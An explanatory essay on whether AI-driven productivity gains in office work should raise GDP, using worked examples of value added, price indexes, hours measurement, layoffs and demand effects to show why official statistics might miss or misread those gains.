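# Should AI's productivity gains in office work show up in GDP, and why might the statistics miss them?

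## What do GDP and productivity statistics count?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, code, images and analysis on request. It has spread quickly through office work, which is paid work done mainly with information, such as writing, coding, administration, advice and management. Many of its users say it saves them hours every week. If so many people are finishing their tasks faster, we would expect gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, to grow faster than it otherwise would.

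Economists disagree about whether AI has already raised productivity across the economy. The US National Academies, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), found substantial gains on certain tasks but a minimal effect on the whole economy, which they considered unsurprising while adoption was still low. Indeed Hiring Lab (August 2026), the research arm of a jobs website, noted that American businesses had increased output for several quarters with hardly any increase in hours worked, and named early effects of AI as one of several possible causes. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, judged the effects on productivity still too new to assess reliably.

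The economist Robert Solow remarked on a similar mismatch in 1987, when offices were filling up with computers: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth then surged between 1995 and 2004, led by the industries that make and use information technology.

### Three ways to add up GDP

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American figures, defines GDP as the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period (*Fundamental Concepts*, 2019). It can calculate the total in three ways, and the example of a very small economy shows why all three give the same result.

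Suppose a law firm sells $20,000 of advice to a furniture manufacturer. The manufacturer uses the advice in running its business and sells $100,000 of chairs to households. Suppose also that neither firm buys anything else, and that there are no taxes or wear on equipment.

| | Law firm | Manufacturer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $20,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Purchases from other producers | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
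| Value added | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Pay | $14,000 | $55,000 | $69,000 |
| Profit | $6,000 | $25,000 | $31,000 |
| Sales to households | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Value added is a producer's sales minus what it buys from other producers and uses up. The two firms' value added totals $100,000, which is the GDP of this economy. Adding up their sales would give $120,000 and count the advice twice, because the price of the chairs already has to cover it. The double counting is large in practice. In 2007, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the gross output of all American industries was $26.2 trillion and GDP was $14.5 trillion.

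The same $100,000 also appears as income, because whatever a firm keeps after paying its suppliers goes to its staff as pay or to its owners as profit. In the actual national accounts, this total is called gross domestic income, and it also includes depreciation and taxes on production, minus subsidies.

Adding up spending gives the same figure, because households paid $100,000 for chairs. Statisticians count only final uses, meaning household consumption, investment, government purchases and exports. They then subtract imports to remove foreign production, because retail sales data do not distinguish a domestic chair from a foreign one (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2025).

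With real data the totals do not quite match. The Bureau of Economic Analysis adjusts the spending and value-added totals until they are equal, but leaves a gap between spending and income, which *BEA's Economic Accounts, Part 3* (2026) calls the "statistical discrepancy". About 30 days after a quarter ends, the bureau publishes an advance estimate of GDP from spending alone, because the data for the other two methods arrive later. This early figure relies on partial data, so a small effect of AI could easily disappear in later revisions.

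### Where office work sits in the accounts

The law firm's advice is an intermediate input, a good or service that one producer buys from another and uses up in production. Much other office work is too, including audits, advertising campaigns, consultants' reports and contracts between companies. Much of the rest is done by a firm's own employees for its own use. The furniture manufacturer employs a bookkeeper, a personnel manager and someone who prepares slides for meetings. Their pay is part of the manufacturer's value added, so GDP includes their work, but only as part of the value of chairs. The manufacturer doesn't sell their work separately, so statisticians have no separate product to observe.

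Total value added is the same whether the manufacturer buys legal work from a law firm or has its own employees do it. If it dropped the law firm and hired its own lawyers for the same $20,000, its value added would rise to $100,000 and the law firm's would fall to zero.

Some office work counts as a final use, such as a tax return an accountant prepares for a family or consulting sold to a client abroad. Software that a company will use for years also counts, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis has treated it as investment since 1999. But most office work is an input to other goods and services.

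Carpinelli and colleagues describe AI services, too, as final consumption in some cases and intermediate inputs in others. A household's chatbot subscription adds to consumption directly, while a law firm's is an intermediate input. Suppose the firm in the example starts paying $1,000 for an AI service and charges its client the same as before. Its value added drops to $19,000, the AI company's rises by $1,000, and GDP stays at $100,000. If the AI company were foreign, GDP would fall to $99,000, because households would still spend $100,000 but statisticians would subtract $1,000 of imports.

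Coyle and Poquiz point out in *Making AI Count* (2025) that these purchases are hard to trace, because statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy and existing surveys tend to lump AI in with other software. Coyle and Poquiz also doubt that better data on purchases would be enough. If anyone had drawn up tables of inputs and outputs during the industrial revolution, the tables would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system that connected the two. Similarly, a drug company that buys AI-assisted legal and accounting services may look much the same in the data as it did before. They expect such a transformation to show up in conventional statistics only after long lags.

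### From spending to quantities

The GDP described so far is nominal GDP, which is measured in current prices. It rises when an economy produces more, but also when prices rise. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, and its growth is what people usually mean by economic growth.

Statisticians convert spending into real output by dividing it by a price index, also called a deflator. Suppose spending on chairs rises from $100,000 to $108,000 in a year, while the price index for chairs rises from 100 to 102. Dividing $108,000 by 1.02 gives about $105,900 in the first year's prices, so statisticians estimate, without counting any chairs, that the quantity grew by 5.9%. If the index had risen to 105 instead, the same spending would imply growth of only 2.9%. An error in the price index therefore causes an error of almost the same size in real output, in the opposite direction.

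The Bureau of Economic Analysis treats an improvement in quality as an increase in quantity. If chairs start lasting twice as long but their price stays the same, the price index for chairs should fall and real output should rise. Statisticians can at least look up the same chair model in two successive years, but legal advice is much harder to price this way because no two cases are alike.

The bureau combines the separate series into a measure for the whole economy using a Fisher formula. It calculates the growth in quantities at the earlier period's prices and again at the later period's prices, takes the geometric mean of the two, and links the results from period to period.

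### Production and welfare

Real GDP still measures only production. Simon Kuznets, who drew up early estimates of American national income in the 1930s, warned Congress at the time against using them to judge the nation's welfare. Sichel (2020), in *GDP and Beyond*, likewise says that GDP was always meant to measure the value of production, and that although people widely use GDP per person as a proxy for welfare, it omits much that welfare includes.

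AI can make people better off without raising GDP. An analyst who uses it to finish the usual day's work by four o'clock and then goes home gains free time, but GDP is unchanged. People who use a free chatbot to plan a holiday get something they value, but there is no sale to record. According to figures cited by Coyle and Poquiz, about 15.5 million of the estimated 400 million people who used OpenAI's products every week in May 2025 subscribed to its standard paid service. So even if AI had added nothing to GDP, its users could still be right to find it useful.

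### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked, so its growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours. For the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that nonfarm business output grew at an annualised 1.7% and hours at 0.3%, so productivity grew at 1.4%. Productivity can rise without better technology or harder work. A firm that gives each employee more equipment will usually get more output per hour, but it has to pay for the equipment.

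Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to take such things out. It is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of total costs:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth)

In a hypothetical economy, output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 4%. Labour accounts for 60% of costs and capital for 40%, so labour contributes 0.6 points of the growth and capital 1.6, which leaves 0.8 points for TFP. Labour productivity grows by 2%, and 1.2 points of that come from each hour of work having more capital behind it. Heavy company spending on computers and data centres can therefore raise labour productivity a good deal while TFP hardly moves.

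The method goes back to Solow, and economists often call TFP "the residual". In *Productivity Measures*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists among its possible sources new technology, better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses. TFP also includes errors in measuring output or inputs, so a change in TFP is not enough by itself to show that AI was the cause.

To calculate TFP, the Bureau of Labor Statistics groups workers by age, education and sex and weights each group's hours by pay, so an hour from an experienced graduate counts for more than an hour from a school-leaver (*Office of Productivity and Technology*). For a single industry, it compares output with purchased energy, materials and services as well as labour and capital. An advertising agency's AI subscription therefore counts as an input, and TFP rises only if output grows by more than all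 the inputs combined.

The best-known American productivity series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, leaves out general government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the housing services that homeowners provide to themselves. The remaining business sector accounted for about 77% of GDP in 2025, and the nonfarm business sector, the usual headline, for about 76%. The series excludes government and nonprofits because statisticians estimate their output mainly from what they pay their staff. Output measured this way follows input more or less by construction, so it would show little or no productivity growth even if staff became more productive. Tax offices, state universities and charity hospitals all employ many office workers, but the headline figure excludes these organizations' own output and hours, however much faster AI makes their staff.

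### How statisticians estimate hours

Hours worked, the denominator in the productivity ratio, are hard to measure for office staff. The main source is a monthly payroll survey, which covered about 689,000 workplaces in 2022 and collects the hours that employers pay for. In the questionnaire, the Bureau of Labor Statistics instructs employers to report the standard working week for salaried staff, so a manager on a 40-hour contract is recorded as working 40 hours whether she worked 30 or 60.

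Since November 2022 the bureau has used two ratios to turn hours paid into hours worked:

hours worked = hours paid × (paid hours worked ÷ hours paid) × (all hours worked ÷ paid hours worked)

Statisticians multiply paid hours by two ratios to estimate hours worked. The first comes from a survey of employers and removes holidays and sick leave. The second comes from a survey of about 60,000 households and adds unpaid work on evenings and weekends. If leave takes up a tenth of paid time and unpaid work adds 5% to the rest, a paid week of 40 hours becomes 40 × 0.9 × 1.05, or 37.8 hours worked.

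The household survey doesn't directly record how many hours salaried people are paid for, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in most cases that it is no more than 40. If someone usually works 45 hours, the bureau then treats five of them as unpaid. The survey also relies on people remembering their hours. When two economists, Harley Frazis and Jay Stewart, compared it with time-use diaries, they found its answers accurate on average, but more educated people overstated their hours and less educated people understated them. A lapse in government funding stopped the household survey for October 2025. *Productivity program treatment of missing October 2025 source data* describes replacing the missing data with a weighted combination of September and November data.

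An error in estimated hours does little harm to measured productivity growth if it stays constant. *A New Methodology for Estimating Hours Worked for U.S. Labor Productivity Measurement* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2022 method raised estimated hours by about 2.8% and left their long-run growth nearly unchanged. AI could produce an error that changes over time. If it cuts a lawyer's usual week from 46 hours to 42, the household survey can pick up the difference, because the lost hours were unpaid. But if it lets an analyst on a 40-hour salary go home after 36, her employer still reports 40. Even if she tells the household survey that she now usually works 36 hours, the bureau's method also treats 36 as her paid hours, so it finds no gap between hours worked and hours paid and leaves the employer's figure unchanged. If she instead stays at her desk with nothing to do, those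 hours count as work, as coffee breaks do.

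## If AI makes office workers more productive, must GDP rise?

GDP doesn't have to rise when AI makes office workers more productive. Suppose an analyst uses AI to finish a report in four hours instead of five. The spare hour can raise GDP only if she uses it to produce something that her employer then sells. The sale also has to add to the country's total income, not just move income from one firm to another. Even then, real GDP rises only if statisticians can tell that the economy has produced more.

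### Four outcomes at one consultancy

Suppose a consultancy sells $10 million of financial plans a year to companies and families. It buys $2 million of goods and services from other producers, so its value added is $8 million. It pays $6 million of this to its staff, and the other $2 million is profit for its owners.

The consultancy then starts paying $0.2 million a year for an AI service, which raises the consultancy's output per hour by 25%. The AI company is in the same country and buys nothing from other producers, so all $0.2 million is its value added. We assume for now that nothing else in the economy changes and that anyone who loses a job doesn't find another.

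In Case A, the consultancy keeps all its staff and sells 25% more plans at the same price. Sales rise to $12.5 million. Other purchases stay at $2 million and the AI service costs $0.2 million, which leaves value added of $10.3 million. Pay is still $6 million, so profit more than doubles to $4.3 million. Adding the AI company's $0.2 million gives $10.5 million, so GDP is $2.5 million higher than before. If the consultancy also had to buy more from its other suppliers, its value added would rise by less and theirs by more, but the total would be the same as long as those suppliers were domestic.

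In Case A, the effect on GDP depends on who buys the extra plans. Families and foreign clients are final buyers, so their purchases count in full. If domestic companies buy the plans, their costs rise by $2.5 million, and GDP rises only by what the plans help them add to their own output. A company normally buys advice only if it expects to earn the money back. But it might do that by taking customers from a competitor, in which case the country as a whole produces no more than before.

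In Case B, the consultancy sells the same number of plans as before. It needs only 80% of the hours (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8), so it cuts its staff by a fifth. Pay falls to $4.8 million, and profit after the AI bill rises to $3 million. The consultancy's value added is now $7.8 million and the AI company's is $0.2 million, so GDP is unchanged even though each remaining employee produces 25% more.

Case C starts with the same staff cuts, but rival consultancies have bought the same AI service, and competition forces the price of a plan down by 10%. Sales fall to $9 million and profit returns to $2 million. The clients pay $1 million less for the same plans. If they are companies, their value added rises by $1 million and nominal GDP doesn't change. If they are families, the saving doesn't count as value added, so nominal GDP falls by $1 million.

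The families still get as many plans as before, so real GDP ought to stay the same. It does if the price index for financial plans falls by 10%, because $9 million divided by 0.9 is $10 million. If the index misses the price cut, a real risk when the work differs from client to client, statisticians will conclude that the consultancy produced 10% fewer plans, and real GDP will fall by $1 million too.

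In Case D, the consultancy keeps its staff and sells no more than before, and the staff are idle during the time AI saves. Paying for AI cuts profit by $0.2 million to $1.8 million, but the AI company earns that $0.2 million, so GDP stays the same. Measured productivity doesn't change either, since idle hours at a desk still count as hours worked. The owners would have little reason to keep paying for AI unless they expected a benefit later.

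The table gives the results in millions of dollars. GDP here means the value added of the consultancy and the AI company, plus any change in the clients' value added. Productivity is the consultancy's real sales divided by its hours.

| | Pay | Profit | Nominal GDP | Real GDP | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | |
| A: more sales | 6.0 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 | +25% |
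| B: fewer staff | 4.8 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | +25% |
| C: fewer staff and a lower price, company clients | 4.8 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | +25%, or +12.5% if the index misses the price cut |
| C: fewer staff and a lower price, family clients | 4.8 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 8.0, or 7.0 if the index misses the price cut | +25%, or +12.5% if the index misses the price cut |
| D: slack | 6.0 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | No change |

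If the clients are companies, a faulty index doesn't affect real GDP. Statisticians would underestimate the consultancy's output by $1 million, but they would also underestimate what its clients used up by $1 million, and so overestimate the clients' value added by the same amount. The two errors cancel in GDP, but the consultancy would look less productive than it is and its clients would look more productive than they are.

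If the AI company is foreign, pay and profit stay the same, but the $0.2 million spent on AI becomes an import, so each GDP figure after AI arrives is $0.2 million lower. GDP then rises by only $2.3 million in Case A and falls by $0.2 million in Cases B and D. In Case C, nominal GDP falls by $0.2 million with company clients and by $1.2 million with families. A firm can therefore become 25% more productive while its country's GDP falls slightly. In Case D the country really is worse off, because it pays a foreign supplier to save time that the staff then waste.

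When AI replaces a paid service, the effect on nominal GDP depends on whether the client was a company or a family. *AI Dark Output*, an essay from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, describes a company that used to pay an outside provider $10,000 for a personnel service and now does the same work itself with $10 of AI. SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP has fallen by $9,990, which would be right for nominal GDP if a family had been buying the service. But because the buyer was a company, the service was an intermediate input. The provider loses $10,000 of sales, while the buyer's value added rises by $9,990 and the AI company's by $10, so nominal GDP doesn't change if the provider bought nothing from other producers.

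It would also be right if the buyer passed its entire saving on to families by charging less for its products. The change in real GDP would then depend on the price index for those products.

SemiAnalysis also considers an AI provider with enough market power to keep charging the full $10,000. The output stays in the national accounts because it is still sold, even though the wages disappear. This is Case B again, with the gain going to the provider's owners.

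### Who gets the gain?

GDP is the same in Case B as in Case C with company clients, but different people benefit. In both, the former staff lose $1.2 million of pay and the AI company gains $0.2 million. The other $1 million goes to the consultancy's owners in Case B and to its clients in Case C.

The staff can also get a share of the gain. Suppose they negotiate a 20% raise in Case A. Pay rises to $7.2 million and profit to $3.1 million instead of $4.3 million, and GDP is still $2.5 million higher than before AI. The staff could also take the gain as free time. The consultancy can produce its usual number of plans in 80% of the hours, so everyone could work four days a week instead of five for the same annual pay. GDP would stay at $8 million, and the owners would be $0.2 million worse off because they would pay the AI bill.

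According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a company may share the gain through higher pay or shorter hours, use it to expand, or cut staff and keep the surplus. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that the outcome depends on competition, ownership, the demand for labour, taxes, collective bargaining and how much say workers have in the use of AI. Firms with market power can keep more of the gain instead of passing it on to customers. A powerful AI supplier's licence terms may reduce the margins of small firms that depend on it. In Case B, the AI company could raise its price from $0.2 million to $1.2 million before the consultancy's profit fell back to its original level.

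The economist Dean Baker doubts that AI companies will capture much of the gain from AI. In *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, he compares them to internet providers such as Verizon and Comcast, which are large and profitable but have captured only a tiny fraction of what society has gained from the internet. He expects cheap Chinese AI to hold prices down even if American competition policy is weak. If he is right, more of the gain will go to the firms that use AI, or to their customers.

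Clients of professional firms are already asking for a share of the savings from AI. LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup were pressing large law firms to show how savings from AI had reduced their bills. Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* quoted Citigroup's head of legal, Adam Meshel, as saying that if lawyers were spending fewer hours on a matter, "our expectation is for costs to come down significantly per transaction". It also reported that Morgan Stanley planned to put most of its outside legal work up for competitive bidding, with alternatives to hourly billing such as fixed fees. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) described similar pressure on Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms to pass on savings.

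These reports show that clients want lower fees, but they don't measure how far fees have fallen. The banks' legal work is also an intermediate input, so if fees do fall, law partners will at first earn less and banks will make more profit. Nominal GDP won't change unless the banks then charge their own customers less or do more business.

It is hard to tell from national figures on pay and profit which of the four cases is happening. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reported that workers were receiving a smaller share of US income than ever before. This may not reflect Case B on a national scale, because Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said that the productivity gains so far predated AI. Workers' share of income is also a poor guide to job losses. At the consultancy in the four cases, pay starts at 75% of value added.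 It falls to 62% in Case B, where a fifth of the staff lose their jobs, and to 58% in Case A, where nobody does.

### When does real GDP rise?

Real GDP rises when people use time freed by AI to produce more or better final output. That output can come from different employees or a different firm. In Case A, the consultancy's own staff use their saved time to produce more plans. In Case B, nobody has yet used the freed time, so real GDP can't rise.

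GDP can still rise in Case B if the former staff find other work. *Will AI be the next growth engine?* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that workers freed up by AI can move to other jobs that raise GDP. If the consultancy's former employees moved to other firms and added $1.2 million of value there, the same as their old pay, GDP would rise by that amount.

Case B is also extreme, because it holds both price and sales fixed. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, explains in *Understanding AI and Productivity* why this is unlikely to last. When a firm's costs fall, it will normally want to charge less, and customers will buy more. He adds that this happens even without strong competition, since a monopoly also usually makes more money by lowering its price when its costs fall.

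Suppose the consultancy lowers its price by 10% and families buy 10% more plans. It needs 88% of its original hours, because 1.1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88, so 12% of the staff lose their jobs instead of 20%. Sales are $9.9 million, pay is $5.28 million and profit is $2.42 million. The extra plans are worth $1 million at the old prices, so real GDP rises by $1 million if the price index is accurate. Nominal GDP falls by $0.1 million. The consultancy would have to sell 25% more plans to keep all its staff, and more than that to need new hires.

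Demand won't necessarily grow by that much. Syverson says only that the two effects work against each other, so that if productivity doubled, employment wouldn't fall by half. Few families want a second financial plan, however cheap it gets. But they could spend what they save on something else, such as restaurant meals, and restaurants would then need more cooks and waiters. Syverson thinks industries with slower productivity growth could absorb workers in this way, as manufacturing did when farms needed fewer people, and as services did later.

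How fast productivity grows matters too. According to Syverson, electricity, computers and other earlier technologies with uses across most of the economy raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and the economy easily absorbed the effects on employment. If AI raised productivity growth by 5 to 10% a year, he thinks workers might not be able to move to other work quickly enough. The time AI freed would then go unused for longer, and GDP would rise by less than the technology allowed.

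Output can also get better instead of larger. Suppose the staff in Case D spend the saved hours checking each plan more carefully instead of sitting idle, and the consultancy doesn't charge extra. Sales, pay and profit don't change, but real GDP should still rise if statisticians notice the improvement and lower the price index for plans.

Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, argue that when AI improves the quality of work without changing the number of staff or the amount of equipment, the improvement often doesn't show up in a firm's performance measures. They also say that GDP counts only what people transact, not what AI has transformed. That is too strong as a general claim, because price indexes adjust for quality in many products, but it is close to true for one-off advice.

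### Must a real gain show up as GDP or layoffs?

A common argument holds that if AI has made office workers more productive, we should see either higher GDP or layoffs, and that if we see neither, the gains can't be real. The reasoning is that output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour, so when output per hour goes up, either output rises or hours fall. The consultancy can produce 25% more in the same hours, the same amount in 20% fewer hours, or something in between.

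*AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, used a version of this argument in January 2026 to test claims about AI and jobs. The firm reasoned that if AI were replacing workers at scale, productivity growth should be accelerating. It found that productivity growth had generally not accelerated and concluded that AI was not replacing many people. It suspected that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs because this sounded better to investors than weak demand or past over-hiring. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* similarly infers that if AI isn't yet raising productivity much, it can't yet be reducing the demand for labour much either.

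The arithmetic is correct as long as output means final output and statisticians measure both output and hours properly. But hours can fall without layoffs, as the economist Alex Tabarrok points out in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026). If 40% of people are unemployed and the rest work full time, total hours are the same as if everyone works a three-day week. The consultancy's staff could all take Fridays off, which would be a real gain without layoffs or an increase in GDP. A firm can also reduce employment without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

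The time AI saves may also become slack, as in Case D. The staff do their tasks faster and may enjoy their jobs more, but the consultancy neither sells more nor employs fewer people. Whether this is a productivity gain depends on what we mean by productivity, because output per hour has risen for each task but not for the whole working day.

Sometimes AI helps competitors do more work, but their efforts cancel out. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* describes lawyers who use AI to analyse every possible precedent before they argue a case. If the lawyers on the other side do the same, neither side gains a lasting advantage. Something similar happens when marketing departments compete for the same customers. Everyone may be busy producing more documents, so there are no layoffs, but consumers get nothing extra and GDP doesn't rise.

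Errors in price indexes cause a different problem, because they can hide a productivity gain even when there are layoffs. Suppose competition in Case C forces the price of a plan down by 20% instead of 10%. The consultancy would still make a profit of $1 million. If its clients are families and the index records none of the price cut, statisticians will find that output has fallen by 20%. Hours have also fallen by 20%, so measured productivity hasn't changed. The test that Oxford Economics proposed would therefore show no effect from AI, even though a fifth of the staff have lost their jobs to it. The index error affects GDP only when the services are sold to final buyers, because it cancels out when the clients are companies.

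Layoffs don't prove a large gain either. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoğlu and Johnson (2023) use the term "so-so automation" for technology that replaces workers without improving productivity much. Their example is the self-checkout till, which shifts the scanning to customers. They contrast it with car manufacturing in the early twentieth century, which was so productive that it created jobs in oil, steel and chemicals. In our example, AI would be so-so if it cost $1.1 million. The consultancy would still cut a fifth of its staff to save $1.2 million in pay, but it would be only $0.1 million better off. Its output per hour of labour would rise by 25%, as in Case B. If the AI company's price reflected what it spent on electricity, chips and engineers, total factor productivity would barely rise, because those resources would have replaced the former staff.

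Average productivity can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. This raises the average without making anyone more productive. So faster productivity growth wouldn't show that AI was replacing workers, and a lack of faster growth doesn't entirely rule that out.

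The test works best for very large effects. Lichtenberg reports that employers attributed nearly 55,000 American job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5% of all the cuts in the same count. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so if AI had taken over all 55,000 jobs with no loss of output, national productivity would have risen by about 0.03%, too little to detect. Even ten times as many cuts would have raised it by only about a third of a percent. The test is reasonable for Oxford Economics's question, which was about large-scale replacement, but it can't show whether the companies that blamed AI for smaller cuts were telling the truth.

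Averages for the whole economy can also hide changes in particular industries. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reported in November that output per worker was rising fast in a few American industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrank. This looks like Case B, although the pattern alone doesn't prove that AI is responsible.

By mid-2026, there was no strong sign of either higher GDP or widespread layoffs in the economy as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market and small effects on productivity growth. If AI's gains must show up as either higher GDP or layoffs, these findings imply that the gains were small. That may well be correct, but the paper has more direct evidence for it, because it found that most firms were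 still not using AI very intensively, or at all. In the firms that were, shorter hours, slack, better work at the same price and price cuts that the index missed could all have produced real benefits without a visible rise in GDP or a wave of layoffs.

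## What do job losses do to GDP and to productivity?

Like the consultancy in Case B, a whole economy can become more productive through layoffs without any increase in GDP, because output is by definition hours worked times output per hour.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 office workers. Each works 2,000 hours a year and adds $100,000 of value, so GDP is $100 million and output per hour is $50. AI then lets 900 of them do all the work, and their employers lay off the other 100. For simplicity, assume the AI costs nothing and prices don't change. GDP stays at $100 million while hours fall from 2 million to 1.8 million, so output per hour rises by 11%, to $55.56. GDP will rise only if the 100 people who lost their jobs produce something else.

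### What happens to 100 displaced workers?

The table compares three outcomes. The 100 people may find new jobs in which they add as much value as before, find jobs in which they add half as much, or stay unemployed.

| | GDP | Hours | Output per hour | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 million | 2.0 million | $50.00 | |
| New jobs, same value added | $110 million | 2.0 million | $55.00 | +10% |
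| New jobs, half the value added | $105 million | 2.0 million | $52.50 | +5% |
| Unemployment | $100 million | 1.8 million | $55.56 | +11% |

Productivity rises most if all 100 stay unemployed, which is the worst outcome for GDP. If they take jobs at half their old value added, they lower average productivity, but the country produces $5 million more. Faster growth in output per hour therefore doesn't always mean the country is better off. GDP per person doesn't have this problem, because it divides output by the whole population, including people without jobs.

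The effect on GDP also depends on how long people search for work. If the 100 find equally productive jobs after three months, they add $7.5 million to GDP in the first year instead of $10 million. If they need eight months, they add $3.3 million. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, asked American adults how long a worker displaced by AI would take to find a job in a new occupation. The median answer was about eight months.

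Past job losses suggest an outcome somewhere between the first two. According to research that Korinek and colleagues cite, displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20% less than before, and the losses fall mainly on those who change occupation. If pay is a rough guide to what a worker adds, a 15% loss for all 100 would put GDP at $108.5 million. But many office workers don't change occupation easily. Korinek and colleagues report that unemployed sales and office workers take a job outside management, professional, sales and office work 28% of the time, and managers and professionals only 10% of the time. They also expect switching to be harder when many people try it at once.

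The original employers may not hire people back, even though average output per worker has risen from $100,000 to $111,000. Acemoğlu and Johnson point out that firms decide whether to hire by looking at what one more worker would add, not at the average. If AI can handle any extra orders without extra staff, the 901st worker adds almost nothing.

### Why do averages rise when junior staff leave?

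Average productivity can also rise because the mix of workers changes. Suppose a firm employs 60 senior staff, who each add $150,000 of value and earn $100,000, and 40 juniors, who each add $75,000 and earn $50,000. The firm's value added is $12 million, or $120,000 per person, and average pay is $80,000. Then 20 juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them. AI plays no part, and nobody takes over their work.

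The firm's value added falls 12.5%, to $10.5 million. But value added per person rises to $131,250 and average pay rises to $87,500, both up 9.4%, although nobody has become better at the job or received a raise. Economists call this a composition effect.

If AI had taken over the 20 juniors' work, value added would have stayed at $12 million, and value added per person would have risen by 25%. More than a third of that rise would still have come from the change in the mix of staff.

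The headline American figure for labour productivity counts every hour equally, so it includes composition effects. TFP weights hours by pay, which removes most of these effects. When the 20 juniors leave and their work stops, the firm's pay-weighted labour input falls by 12.5%, from $8 million to $7 million. Output falls by the same percentage, so TFP doesn't change if labour is the only input.

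Average pay rises when an industry hires fewer beginners, so wage growth can make a weak job market look healthy. A column in The Japan Times (2025) noted that wage growth had sped up for the 22 million Americans in professional and business services, even as young graduates struggled to find work, and concluded that AI was creating both winners and losers among white-collar workers. That may be so, but the faster wage growth could also reflect reduced hiring of beginners. A wage index that follows the same jobs over time would be a better test of whether experienced staff were getting larger raises.

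### Can lost pay reduce demand?

So far we have assumed that employers can still sell $100 million of output after they lay off 100 people. This may not be true, because the people who lose their jobs are also customers.

Suppose each of the 100 laid-off workers earned $60,000. If they stay unemployed, $6 million a year moves from pay to profit. Suppose the workers cut their spending by 90% of the pay they lost, or $5.4 million, while the owners spend 40% of their extra profit, or $2.4 million. Household spending falls by $3 million. Unless investment, government purchases or exports make up the difference, firms can sell only $97 million of output. They will cut production, and perhaps more jobs, which reduces spending again.

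Unsold goods count as investment in inventories, so a furniture manufacturer could keep GDP up for a while by filling its warehouse. A consultancy can't do the same, because advice can't be stored. Unemployment benefits and lower interest rates counteract the fall in demand, as do price cuts, which let everyone else buy more.

In February 2026 two financial firms disagreed publicly about this argument. CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written with Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028 and presented as a scenario, not a prediction. In this scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend much of the saving on more AI, which allows further layoffs. GDP and productivity grow fast at first. But the displaced workers spend less, so companies that sell to them lose business and use AI to cut their own costs, and the cycle continues. By June 2028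 unemployment is 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38%.

CitriniResearch uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that the national accounts record but that never circulates through the rest of the economy. It says that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, and it describes a fictional product manager who loses a $180,000 job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000.

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, replied that the scenario breaks the rules of national accounting. If real GDP rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, so output can't surge while total spending collapses. It accepted that owners spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do, but said they still spend some of it. Profits end up as investment, dividends or taxes, and somebody eventually spends most of that money.

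Both firms had a commercial interest in what investors believed. CitriniResearch sells investment research. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the memo had unsettled markets in which Citadel Securities trades. But we can check both firms' arguments against the national accounts without relying on either firm.

One of CitriniResearch's own examples shows what is wrong with Ghost GDP. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The employees lose $30 million. The AI supplier receives $15 million more, and the other $15 million becomes either profit for the company or savings for its customers. None of the $30 million has vanished, and the AI's owners can spend what they earn from it, although some of the money may go abroad if the AI supplier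 or its own suppliers are foreign.

The product manager's move to driving doesn't reduce GDP by itself either. If AI now does her old work and people pay $45,000 for her driving, the economy produces more than before. But she is much worse off, and so are other drivers if the competition lowers their pay.

Citadel Securities is therefore right about the identity, which requires spending to equal output. But both can fall together, as they do in a depression. In the example with 100 unemployed workers, spending and output could match at $97 million just as well as at $100 million.

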